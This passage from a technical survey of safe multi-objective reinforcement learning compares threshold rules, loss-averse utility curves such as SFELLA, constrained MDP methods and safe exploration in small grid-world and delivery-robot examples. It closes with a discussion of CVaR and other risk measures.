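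TLO sometimes made the agent stop moving during learning. Early on, the agent tries many actions at random, so it often picks up two bottles. It has no action for putting one down, and carrying both to the other end has a 27.1% chance of a drop. If that risk is too high to meet the threshold, the agent stands still, which loses it a point per step but breaks nothing. It moves again only when it takes a random action. As random actions become rarer, the agent stops picking up the second bottle and no longer gets stuck.

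Smith and colleagues saw the effect in the breakable-bottles task. In some repetitions, TLO's primary return stalled at around episode 2,000 and did not catch up until around episode 4,000. They acknowledge that TLO's strict priority is probably right where a minimum level of safety is essential and the task is optional. They also propose that the agent consult a person whenever a non-linear rule blocks the action that a simple sum would choose and no other usable plan is left.

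Vamplew and colleagues also found that noisy Q-values interact badly with non-linear rules, which is a different problem from standing still. A small example shows how this can happen with a threshold. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing 1 point of harm, the agent's estimate is correctly −0.10, the threshold is −0.15 and the learning rate is 0.1. One unlucky drop changes the estimate to

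$$0.9 \times (-0.10) + 0.1 \times (-1) = -0.19$$

The agent now avoids the action because it misses the threshold. Three harmless tries would bring the estimate back above −0.15, but the agent has little reason to try the action again. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the same error would change the action's score by only 0.09 points, which rarely matters when the routes differ by 2 points or more.

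*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) describes such problems even in a task where the agent stores its Q-values in a table and the only noise comes from random events in the environment.

### Curved utility functions

Smith and colleagues wanted a rule without a sudden cut-off, partly because designers may not know where to put a threshold. Their alternative is to pass each objective through a curve that makes losses count for more than gains, and then add the results:

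$$u(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f(x_i)$$

They call this *soft maximin*, because it gives most weight to the worst objective without ignoring the others. An earlier function of this kind, published by Rolf in 2020, is MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials):

$$f_{\text{MORE}}(x) = -e^{-x}$$

*Exponential loss aversion* (ELA) adds 1, so that an outcome of 0 scores 0:

$$f_{\text{ELA}}(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$$

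Adding a constant doesn't change which action is best, and a check by Smith and colleagues found that ELA and MORE behaved identically. Under both, gains soon stop mattering, since ELA can never give an objective more than 1 point. *Split-function exp-log loss aversion* (SFELLA) therefore uses a logarithm for gains, which keeps rising:

$$f_{\text{SFELLA}}(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

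*Linear-exponential loss aversion* (LELA) adds a straight line, $f_{\text{LELA}}(x) = 1 - e^{-x} + x$, so that large gains keep almost their full value. *Squared error based alignment* (SEBA) is the only one of these functions that treats the two objectives differently. It leaves the primary return $x_P$ as it is and squares the harm $x_A$, which must be 0 or negative:

$$u_{\text{SEBA}} = x_P - x_A^2$$

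Suppose one action gives a task return of 10 with 2 points of harm, written (10, −2), and another gives (3, 0).

| Rule | (10, −2) | (3, 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 8 | 3 | (10, −2) |
| SEBA | 6 | 3 | (10, −2) |
| LELA | 2.61 | 3.95 | (3, 0) |
| SFELLA | −3.99 | 1.39 | (3, 0) |
| ELA | −5.39 | 0.95 | (3, 0) |
| MORE | −7.39 | −1.05 | (3, 0) |

For SFELLA, the first score is $\ln 11 + (1 - e^2) = 2.40 - 6.39$. To match the harmless action, the harmful one would need a task return of about 2,380, or 3.44 if it did only 0.1 points of harm. A modest gain can therefore offset minor harm under SFELLA, but only an enormous gain can offset serious harm. Under ELA, no task return could make up for 2 points of harm.

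Smith and colleagues see an advantage in treating every objective alike, because designers don't have to decide in advance which one to prioritise. For a risk objective, equal treatment also seems to have a drawback. SFELLA scores a task return of −5 without harm at −147, and a task return of 3 with 2 points of harm at −5. An agent that is doing badly at its task will therefore accept considerable harm to avoid doing worse.

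*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) explains that an agent can apply these functions either to each reward or to the Q-values when it chooses an action. The experiments on the four tasks apply them to Q-values, which are averages. A certain loss of 0.1 and a 1% chance of losing 10 have the same Q-value, so SFELLA scores both at about −0.11. If SFELLA were applied to each reward before averaging, the gamble would score about −220. The agents are therefore averse to a poor average on any one objective, but indifferent to a rare disaster if it lowers the average only slightly.

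### Learning speed and final behaviour

In their first experiment, Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and then tested it for 100 more. They repeated every setting 100 times. The table gives average hidden scores with the original rewards.

| Task | Period | Weighted sum | SEBA | SFELLA | TLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | During training | 1.48 | 1.43 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
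| | After training | 27.42 | 25.90 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | During training | 28.76 | 28.71 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| | After training | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | During training | −0.47 | −0.48 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| | After training | 25.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | During training | −14.97 | −14.98 | −10.29 | 10.76 |
| | After training | −4.00 | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

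SFELLA scored higher than TLO during training on three of the four tasks, but the two scored equally well on those three after training. The difference during training was largest with breakable bottles, where TLO had its episodes of paralysis. Scores during training matter most for an agent that has to learn in the real world, where its mistakes do real damage. If the agent can train in a simulator, the scores after training are more important, and SFELLA has no advantage in those.

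The breakable-bottles result follows from the functions. With equal weights, carrying both bottles is worth $41.6 - 0.27 \approx 41.3$ to the weighted-sum agent and carrying one at a time is worth 36, so it carries both. Its score of 27.42 is close to the expected 28.0. SFELLA reduces the gap in task returns to $\ln 42.6 - \ln 37 \approx 0.14$, which is smaller than its penalty of 0.31 for the risk of a drop, so its agent makes two trips.

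ELA did well during training only on breakable bottles, where it scored 4.08. It scored −9.33 on Doors and 16.35 on unbreakable bottles. One likely reason is that ELA assigns almost the same value to good and better task returns. The values for returns of 36 and 44 differ by about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is near the limit of a computer's ordinary precision.

SEBA failed because its formula did not fit the impact signal. The formula is meant for scores of 0 or below, but the agent receives +1 for closing a door, and squaring turns this into a penalty of 1. SEBA therefore scores closing an open door below leaving it open. Squaring also shrinks the penalty for small risks, so a 27.1% chance of a broken bottle is penalised by only $0.271^2 \approx 0.07$ points. SEBA might do better with the signal Smith and colleagues intended, which counts current violations.

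SFELLA did poorly in Sokoban, averaging 4.36. If the only outcomes were the best route and the corner, 19 of the 100 agents found the best route and 81 pushed the box into the corner. All had the same utility function, so the poor result was probably due partly to learning. Smith and colleagues suggest that in this task it may be especially important to get the impact right before pursuing the goal, as TLO does.

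### Changing the size of the rewards

Smith and colleagues also trained the agents with rewards of different sizes, multiplying either the primary reward or the impact signal by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. Together with the original scale, this made nine settings. They expected SFELLA to handle these changes better than TLO, whose threshold suits one particular scale.

| Impact signal multiplied by | Weighted sum | SFELLA | TLO |
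|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 43 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 43 | 43 |
| 10 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 100 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

Leaving the doors open gains the agent 2 points, so under a weighted sum it closes them only if the penalty for an open door exceeds 2. SFELLA shrinks the gain to $\ln 46 - \ln 44 = 0.044$. When the impact signal is scaled to a tenth, the penalty under SFELLA is 0.105 and the agent closes the doors, but at a hundredth the penalty is 0.010 and it leaves them open. TLO presumably fails at a tenth because a harm of 0.1 meets a threshold that was set to rule out a harm of 1.

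The logarithm also explains why SFELLA performs well with larger primary rewards. Multiplying the returns by 100 adds almost the same amount to the logarithm of each, so the difference between the logarithms for one trip and two in the breakable bottles task stays at 0.14. SFELLA and TLO both scored 36 points in that task at every size of primary reward, while the weighted sum's score fell as low as 16.25.

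Smith and colleagues report that SFELLA did significantly better than TLO during training in 5 of the 16 settings with a rescaled impact signal and worse in 2, though their table appears to mark 6 as better. They call the support for their prediction mixed. In Sokoban, SFELLA reached the best final score once the impact signal was 10 times as large, so it still needed tuning. They had designed it for values mostly between −3 and 3, but returns in these tasks are often around 40. They suggest multiplying each objective by its own constant before applying the curve, though they didn't test this.

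With the impact signal scaled up 100 times, the weighted sum did at least as well as the others after training. It scored 36 with breakable bottles, 43 in Doors, 40 in Sokoban and 43.62 with unbreakable bottles. SFELLA and TLO matched it on the first three but became too cautious with unbreakable bottles, scoring 39.37 and 37.80. This weakens the case for curves and thresholds in these tasks. However, the researchers could see from the hidden score that a weight of 100 was enough, and designers of a real system have no such score.

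### Does a smooth curve speed up learning?

In the second experiment, Smith and colleagues tested whether SFELLA learned faster because it responds to every small change. They rounded one objective at a time to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$, from 0.01 to 100, before applying the curve:

$$x^{(s)} = s \times \text{round}(x/s)$$

In the breakable bottles task, SFELLA's average score during training was 6.61 with impact values rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 to the nearest 1 and 1.39 to the nearest 100. TLO scored 1.82. Rounding the primary values to the nearest 100 reduced SFELLA's score to −40.38. A return of 40 then rounds to 0, so the agent may be unable to tell completing the task from making no progress.

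These results support the explanation, though not in every task. With unbreakable bottles, rounding the impact values to the nearest 1 slightly improved SFELLA's score, from 27.94 to 28.77. The steps also started at zero, while TLO's threshold had been tuned to the tasks. Smith and colleagues suspect that SFELLA would have lost less if they had tuned the position of its steps too.

### Food, drink and gold

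The third experiment has no goal to reach and never ends. In the version that Smith and colleagues copied from Rolf, the agent moves between three squares. On the food square it gains 0.1 food and loses 0.09 drink per step. On the drink square it gains 0.02 drink and loses 0.018 food. On the gap between them it loses 0.001 of each.

A weighted sum with equal weights makes the food square worth 0.01 per step and the drink square 0.002. The agent therefore scores highest by staying on the food square, even as the supply of drink falls without limit. In the tests, the weighted-sum agent settled on a single resource, while the MORE and SFELLA agents moved back and forth between the two. In 100 runs of 20,000 steps, the MORE and SFELLA agents each spent about 56% of the last 5,000 steps on the drink square and about 11% on the food square.

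Smith and colleagues then added a gold square. Gold never runs down, but each step on the square uses up 0.018 food and 0.09 drink. When the square gave 0.1 gold per step, the two agents collected about the same amount. When it gave 1.6, the SFELLA agent spent an average of 258.4 of the last 5,000 steps there and the MORE agent 40.0, over 10 runs each. The SFELLA agent therefore collected about 413 units of gold and the MORE agent 64. The MORE agent visited the square most when it gave between 0.2 and 0.4 gold, and less often when it gave more. Gains under MORE soon lose their value, so a richer square lets the agent collect as much gold as is useful to it in fewer visits.

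SFELLA gave up an average of about 2 points of food and drink per 1,000 steps in exchange for the extra gold. Smith and colleagues regard this as a small loss. For resources that an agent needs to survive, a steady loss could be more serious than it looks. The agents' record of past rewards fades by 1% per step, so a loss of 0.002 per step never adds up to more than $0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2$ in that record, however long it continues.

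The task resembles *homeostasis*, the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as water and temperature within a healthy range. But under MORE and SFELLA more food is always better, whereas a body can also be too hot or have too much of something. Smith and colleagues describe a way to handle this, which is to define the objective as minus the distance from a target:

$$x = -\,|\,\text{current level} - \text{target}\,|$$

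The agent then loses points for going above or below its target, and the loss-averse curve penalises large deviations much more than small ones. The food, drink and gold tasks have no such targets, so they test whether an agent can balance several needs but not whether it stops when it has enough.

### How far small worlds can be trusted

A bottle task has at most 240 states, counting every combination of the agent's position, the bottles in its hands, the bottles delivered and the squares with a bottle on them. The agent can visit each state many times and store a separate estimate for every action in it. Researchers can work out the best policy by hand and see exactly where an agent departs from it.

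These tasks are good at exposing faults. SEBA's penalty for closing a door would be much harder to find in a large simulation, and a rule that fails with two doors is unlikely to be safe in a factory. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the agents never had to deal with a kind of harm that the impact signal left out. The signal covers exactly the bottles, doors and box that the hidden score penalises, apart from the difference in Sokoban between moving a box and leaving it against a wall.

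The tests also involve only two or three objectives. Smith and colleagues hope that SFELLA will handle many more, because designers would not need to find a threshold for each one. But they warn that with enough objectives, almost any action may do badly on at least one, so an agent that avoids every loss may do nothing. They regard the grid worlds as a necessary first step towards complex tasks.

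## Safety as a constraint

With a constraint, designers decide before training how much harm is acceptable, and the agent looks for the best way to do its task within that limit. If they instead give the risk objective a weight or a curve, they find out only after training how much harm the agent does.

The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), to which Eitan Altman devoted a book in 1999. The agent receives a reward and a cost at every step, and the expected total cost has a limit $\tau$:

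$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi \le \tau$$

Here $V_R^\pi$ is the expected task return of policy $\pi$ and $V_C^\pi$ is its expected total cost. The cost is the risk objective with its sign reversed, so lower is better. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and limit. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit $\omega$ on the probability of failure was a constraint of this kind.

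Suppose the delivery robot's owner allows a breakage on at most 5% of deliveries. If the robot must always take the same route, the middle route is best, with 14 points. If it may randomise, it can toss a coin between the short and long routes, which averages 15 points at a risk of exactly 5%. The robot gets no credit for keeping its risk below 5%, so it uses the whole allowance whenever more risk earns more points.

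### Finding the price of the limit

Most algorithms for this problem turn the limit into a price. The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is the number of points the agent loses for each unit of cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_R^\pi - \lambda\,(V_C^\pi - \tau), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is a weighted sum. But the designers don't choose the weight. The *primal-dual* method, also known as the Lagrangian method, finds it by repeating three steps:

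1. Improve the policy at the current multiplier, using the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost as the reward.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is over the limit and lower it if the cost is under, but never below zero: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(V_C^\pi - \tau)\big)$.

The step size $\eta$ determines how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The following example shows training with $\eta = 0.06$ and the robot's risk measured in percentage points.

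| Round | $\lambda$ | Best route at that price | Risk | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 10% | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Short | 10% | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Short | 10% | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Short | 10% | +0.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Long | 0% | −0.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 | Short | 10% | +0.3 |

From here on the robot alternates between the short and long routes, and its long-run average approaches that of the coin toss, 15 points at a 5% risk. With smaller steps, $\lambda$ settles closer to 1. One can also calculate this value directly. For a given $\lambda$, the short route scores $20 - 5\lambda$, the middle route 14 and the long route $10 + 5\lambda$. The correct multiplier minimises the highest of these scores, which happens at $\lambda = 1$, where the short and long routes both score 15. The multiplier also measures how much the robot's average would rise if the owner relaxed the limit.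 At a limit of 6% instead of 5%, the robot can average 16 points instead of 15.

The table shows several weaknesses of the method. The robot exceeded the limit in each of the first four rounds, because the penalty for risk rises only after the limit has been exceeded. If training stops after round 6, the robot will have a policy that takes the short route every time, at twice the permitted risk. Designers therefore need to average the policies from many rounds or pick one of them at random for each run. If the robot must always take the same route, the method never finds the right answer, because no penalty makes the middle route the best.

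The process can also become unstable with neural networks. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the policy and the multiplier change at the same time and affect each other, so a bad update to either can make training diverge.

*Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats meeting a list of requirements as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an opponent picks the requirement on which the policy has the smallest margin. If the agent can keep that margin at zero or above, its policy meets every requirement.

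Suppose the robot's owner asks for at least 14 points and at most a 5% risk. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$ and the long one otherwise, its margins are $10p - 4$ points and $5 - 10p$ percentage points. The smaller margin is largest at $p = 0.45$, where both are 0.5, so the robot can meet both requirements. If the owner asks for 16 points instead, the smaller margin is at most −0.5, so no policy meets both requirements.

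### A limit on the average

The coin toss meets the 5% limit only on average. The robot takes the short route, where the risk is 10%, on half of its runs and the long route, where the risk is zero, on the other half. In 1,000 deliveries the owner should expect about 50 breakages, all on the 500 or so runs past the glassware. To keep the risk on every run to at most 5%, the owner would have to forbid the short route.

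A limit on average damage also allows rare but severe damage. An agent that does 500 points of damage in one run out of 100, and no damage in the others, complies with a limit averaging 5 points per run. Designers who want to rule out this behaviour also need a limit on damage in the worst runs.

### Moving the limit along the Pareto front

Each limit corresponds to a point on the Pareto front, and designers can trace the front by solving the problem for a range of limits.

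| Limit on risk | Best single route | Best average return with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Long, 10 points | 10 |
| 4% | Long, 10 points | 14 |
| 5% | Middle, 14 points | 15 |
| 8% | Middle, 14 points | 18 |
| 10% | Short, 20 points | 20 |

With one task reward and one cost, every policy on the Pareto front solves a constrained problem whose limit equals that policy's own risk. Any policy within the limit that had a higher return would dominate it. Conversely, a policy that solves the constrained problem is on the front unless another policy has the same return at a lower risk.

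A limit can therefore select the middle route, which no weighted sum can, if the algorithm solves the constrained problem directly, without relying on a multiplier. A limit is also easier to discuss than a weight, because the owner can probably say how many breakages in a hundred deliveries are too many.

### Safety as an objective, and the safe Pareto front

Li and colleagues divide earlier work into methods that make safety another objective and methods that make it a constraint. Treating safety as an objective does not by itself guarantee safe behaviour, because the result depends on the weight given to safety. At 0.9 points per percentage point of risk, the robot still takes the short route because that route has the higher utility.

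Treating safety as a constraint is closely related to treating it as a weighted objective. Kim and colleagues observe that the Lagrangian method treats the constraint as an objective and keeps adjusting its weight until the cost is below the limit. This adjustment enforces the safety requirement, so if the algorithm keeps the weight fixed, the designers have to adjust it themselves.

A constraint also changes which policies are worth considering when there are several task objectives. For example, the robot might aim to be fast and save its battery, but have to take the same route every time and keep its risk at or below 5%.

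| Route | Speed | Battery saving | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass corridor | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| Main hall | 7 | 6 | 2% |
| Courtyard | 3 | 9 | 1% |

On speed and battery alone, the glass corridor dominates the main hall, so the ordinary Pareto front consists of the glass corridor and the courtyard. If the owner deletes the glass corridor because it is unsafe, only the slow courtyard is left. But the main hall is also safe, and no other safe route dominates it. The *safe Pareto front*, which contains the safe outcomes that no other safe policy dominates, therefore consists of the main hall and the courtyard. Li and colleagues argue from this that designers can't generally find the safe Pareto front by removing unsafe policies from the ordinary one.

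The main hall is missing from the ordinary front in this example because that front ignores risk. If the owner had kept risk as a third objective, the main hall would have stayed on the front, since it is safer than the glass corridor. The owner could then have discarded every route with a risk above 5% and compared the rest on speed and battery. A separate risk objective is useful even to designers who plan to impose a limit, especially if they haven't chosen the limit yet. However, it makes the front larger, which takes more work to compute.

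### Correcting the policy after a violation

Researchers have tried to enforce a limit without learning a multiplier alongside the policy. A well-known early method is *constrained policy optimisation*, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. Kim and colleagues explain that it approximates the cost as linear in a small region around the current policy, then searches for a suitable step within that region. The approximation can be wrong, so the new policy may still break the limit.

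*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) extends this line of work to several task objectives. Its algorithm estimates the value of the current policy on every objective and every cost. If every cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the algorithm stores the policy and improves it on the task objectives. If not, it picks one cost that is too high and changes the policy to reduce it. At the end, it returns one of the stored policies at random.

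Improving several objectives at once is difficult because their gradients, the directions of change that improve each one fastest, may conflict. A change that makes a robot faster may also make it waste energy, and the objective with the largest gradient can dominate the update. Gu and colleagues choose a direction that maximises the smallest improvement across the objectives while staying close to the weighted average of the gradients.

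Kim and colleagues go further and turn the objectives themselves into constraints. Their algorithm looks for the smallest change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's parameters that meets two sets of conditions:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top \Delta\theta \ge \omega_i e_i, \qquad b_k^\top \Delta\theta + V_{C_k} \le \tau_k$$

The algorithm uses the matrix $H$ to measure the size of a change. The first condition requires the predicted gain on objective $i$, whose gradient is $g_i$, to reach an amount $e_i$ scaled by the user's preference $\omega_i$. The second requires the predicted value of cost $k$, whose gradient is $b_k$, to stay within its limit. If the current policy breaks a limit, the algorithm drops the first set of conditions and searches for the smallest change that brings the costs back down.

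Kim and colleagues tested their algorithm on walking robots with two objectives and three constraints, such as keeping the body balanced, and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without hitting obstacles. It met every constraint in both. In Safety Gymnasium, two of the three rival methods broke a constraint in at least one task, and the third met every constraint but performed poorly when there was only one robot. When Kim and colleagues combined another method for avoiding gradient conflicts with a Lagrange multiplier, it broke one of the constraints on the four-legged robot. This supports their worry about multipliers, although they had added the multipliers to two of the three rival methods themselves, and other researchers might have tuned them better. They acknowledge that their algorithm may cover only a narrow part of the Pareto front, because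 it never lets any objective get worse.

The results of Gu and colleagues are harder to interpret as evidence about safety. On a simulated walker, their method scored more than 800 for movement and more than 600 for height, while an earlier method from DeepMind scored just over 250 and about 800, so neither result dominates the other. On a humanoid, their method matched the earlier one on the first objective and scored about twice as much on the second. But in most tasks the algorithm began to reduce violations only after 40 rounds of training, and in one humanoid task after 5. This delay is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have gone through those rounds with no limit on violations.

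Preprints of both papers appeared in 2024 and the published versions in 2025. In *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) added explicit constraints to an agent that tries to do as well as possible on its worst-performing objective. They tested it on small problems and in a simulation of heating and cooling in buildings. They aim for fairness between objectives within the bounds set by the constraints.

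### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent that learns in the real world can cause harm before its behaviour is corrected. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that real systems have no separate training environment, so exploratory actions usually have consequences. Li and colleagues ask that every policy the agent runs, including the first, satisfy the constraints, which the methods above do not guarantee.

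This is difficult because the agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn whether they are safe. Li and colleagues address this by assuming that the designers already know one policy that stays strictly within every limit, and know its cost. For a self-driving car, they suggest a cautious rule-based controller that avoids collisions and obeys strict speed limits. For the delivery robot, the known policy would be to take the long route.

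Their algorithm combines optimism about rewards with pessimism about costs. It keeps an average of the rewards and costs it has observed for each action in each state, with a margin of error that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. For costs the margin is

$$\xi = \min\Big\{1,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{L}{2N}}\Big\}$$

where $N$ is the number of tries and $L$ grows slowly with the size of the problem and the confidence that the designers want. Each round then has four main steps:

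1. Add the margin to the estimated rewards, so that unfamiliar actions look attractive, and shift the policy towards actions with high rewards.
2. Find the nearest policy that could be safe, using the lowest plausible costs. This is the candidate.
3. Calculate the highest plausible cost $U$ of the candidate, allowing also for uncertainty about where actions lead.
4. If $U$ is above the limit, run the known safe policy with probability $\psi = (U - \tau)/(U - \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is its cost, and the candidate otherwise.

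If no policy passes the second step, the agent runs the known safe policy. The probability $\psi$ in the fourth step satisfies $(1-\psi)\,U + \psi\gamma = \tau$, so it is just high enough to bring the expected cost down to the limit. With several constraints, the agent uses the highest probability that any of them requires.

Suppose the robot knows that the long route is safe but does not know how risky the short one is. Suppose also that the cost falls on a single step, $L$ is 16, and 10% of the robot's tries on the short route end in a breakage. With a 5% limit, the fourth step gives these results.

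| Earlier tries on the short route | Highest plausible risk | Largest share of deliveries by the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 100 | 38% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 11% | 46% |

The share gradually rises towards 50%, so the robot's behaviour approaches the coin toss. The robot stays within the limit throughout, unless its data are by chance so unrepresentative that the true risk lies outside the margin of error.

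Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers can set, every policy the agent runs and the policy it finally returns satisfy every constraint. They describe their algorithms as the first sample-efficient ones to guarantee this for several objectives. Gu and colleagues prove only that, after $T$ rounds, the policy their algorithm returns exceeds the limit by at most order $1/\sqrt{T}$ in expectation.

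"Zero violation" means that the expected cost stays within the limit, though, and this expectation averages over the random choice between the candidate and the safe policy. When the robot takes the short route, its risk is still 10%. Over 100,000 deliveries it could break something 5,000 times without violating the constraint. Li and colleagues also cover limits on the cost of individual steps, but these also apply only to averages.

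### The cost of the guarantee

The agent pays for its caution by learning more slowly. Li and colleagues balance the task objectives with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, and measure how far the returned policy falls short of the best safe one. Leaving out logarithms and terms that shrink faster, their bound on this gap is

$$\big(1 + \phi H\big)\, H^2 |S|^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}}, \qquad \phi = \max_j \frac{D^2}{(\tau_j - \gamma_j)^2}$$

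where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ is the number of steps that each constraint covers. The bound halves when the number of rounds $T$ quadruples. It also depends heavily on how far the known safe policy is below the limit. If that policy has a 4% risk instead of 0% and the limit is 5%, the margin is a fifth as wide and $\phi$ is 25 times as large. Because of the square root, the agent would need 625 times as many rounds to bring that part of the bound back to the same level.

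In each round, the agent also makes one extra run per objective, under the same safety rule, to estimate the best value for that objective, which the scalarisation needs. If users change their preferences, this algorithm has to explore again. A second version explores once, visiting whatever it is most uncertain about, and can then calculate a safe policy for any preference from the stored data. Its bound has an extra term that shrinks as the algorithm does more calculation.

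Designers may know a safe policy without knowing its exact cost. The agent then runs that policy until it can put a reliable upper limit on the cost. This preserves the guarantee but can take a long time. With 100,000 deliveries planned and 95% confidence required, the stopping rule keeps the robot on the long route for about 28,600 deliveries, even if nothing breaks.

If the designers know no safe policy, the agent has to find one, and it may break the limits while it searches. Li and colleagues prove that the total violation stays below a constant, however long the agent runs afterwards, but the constant can be very large. The main term in their bound on the length of the search is $H^4 |S|^2 |A|$ divided by the square of the best available safety margin. For a toy problem with 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 0.05, this is 1.6 billion runs. This is a worst-case bound, so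 an actual search might be much shorter.

The paper is purely theoretical. Its proofs apply to problems with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it would need a neural network to estimate costs, and the margins of error in the proofs don't carry over to such estimates.

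## Rare and severe outcomes

Suppose one route gives the delivery robot a 10% chance of doing 1 point of damage, and another gives it a 0.1% chance of doing 100 points. Both routes average 0.1 points of damage per run, so designers who are more worried about the second route need a risk objective that measures something other than the average.

### Three measures of danger

Let $C$ be the total damage in a run. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean:

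$$\text{Var}(C) = E\big[(C - E[C])^2\big]$$

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average damage over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. A *chance constraint* limits how often the damage may exceed a level $c$:

$$P(C > c) \le \delta$$

| Measure | 10% chance of losing 1 | 0.1% chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 9.99 |
| Average over the worst 10% of runs | 1 | 1 |
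| Average over the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of any damage | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than 50 points | 0% | 0.1% |

On the second route, a tenth of the worst 1% of runs do 100 points of damage and the rest do none, so the average over that 1% is 10. The comparison depends heavily on the settings. CVaR over the worst 10% of runs is the same for both routes, while a chance constraint that allows damage on 1% of runs rules out the first route and allows the second. A chance constraint also doesn't measure how far the damage exceeds $c$.

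Two hazards can each satisfy a chance constraint but together violate it. If each has a 0.6% chance of doing 100 points of damage, both meet a 1% limit, but a robot that faces them independently has about a 1.2% chance of at least one accident. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of two hazards together is never more than the sum of their separate CVaRs. This property is one of the requirements for a *coherent* risk measure. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that variance and simple percentiles are not coherent.

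### Why the steps do not add up

Ordinary learning algorithms need a penalty for each step, and the penalties must add up to the quantity the designers care about. Average damage can be split into per-step penalties this way, but the other three measures can't. For example, suppose the robot passes two shelves and has a 50% chance of doing 1 point of damage at each.

| Measure of total damage | Independent accidents | Both or neither | Exactly one |
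|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the worst half of runs | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of more than 1 point | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Each shelf on its own looks the same in all three cases, so a penalty calculated one shelf at a time cannot produce the last three rows. The average over the worst half is 1 for each shelf, so the total is 2 in every case. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains investment policies with a CVaR penalty at every step, and states that this differs from the CVaR of the total loss.

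As with thresholds, the state has to include the damage so far. A chance constraint is then easy to express: the agent pays 1 when the damage first exceeds $c$, as if it had entered an error state. CVaR takes more work. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed that it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_v \Big\{ v + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E\big[\max(C - v,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

For a fixed $v$, the agent can receive a penalty of $\max(C-v, 0)$ at the end of the run, but the algorithm also has to search for the right $v$. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the agent then receives no reward before the end, so it has little to learn from during the run. Variance is even harder to optimise because it contains the square of an average over all runs, which cannot be calculated from a single run.

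The best plan may also change partway through a run. Suppose an agent's score is its mean return minus 0.1 times the variance. It has a half chance of getting 10 points and otherwise gets nothing, and whenever it gets 10 it can take one more. If it leaves the extra point, its returns average 5 with a variance of 25, for a score of 2.5. If it takes the point, the average is 5.5 and the variance 30.25, for a score of 2.475. At the start, then, the best plan is to leave the extra point. But once the agent has its 10 points, the eleventh is certain, so an agent that applied the same score to the rest of the run would take it.

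Safety limits have the same problem. Suppose the main hall carries no risk but is closed on half the days, when the robot uses a corridor with a 10% risk instead. The overall risk is 5%, so the plan meets a 5% limit when the robot leaves the depot but exceeds it once the robot finds the hall closed. Mead and colleagues distinguish *static* CVaR, which covers the whole run, from *dynamic* CVaR, which the agent reapplies at each step. An agent can optimise the dynamic version one step at a time, but the result is hard to interpret and can be too cautious or too bold.

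### Judging each run

The difference between SER and ESR is where the average goes:

$$\text{SER:}\quad V_u^\pi = u\Big(E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]\Big) \qquad\quad \text{ESR:}\quad V_u^\pi = E\Big[u\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\Big) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

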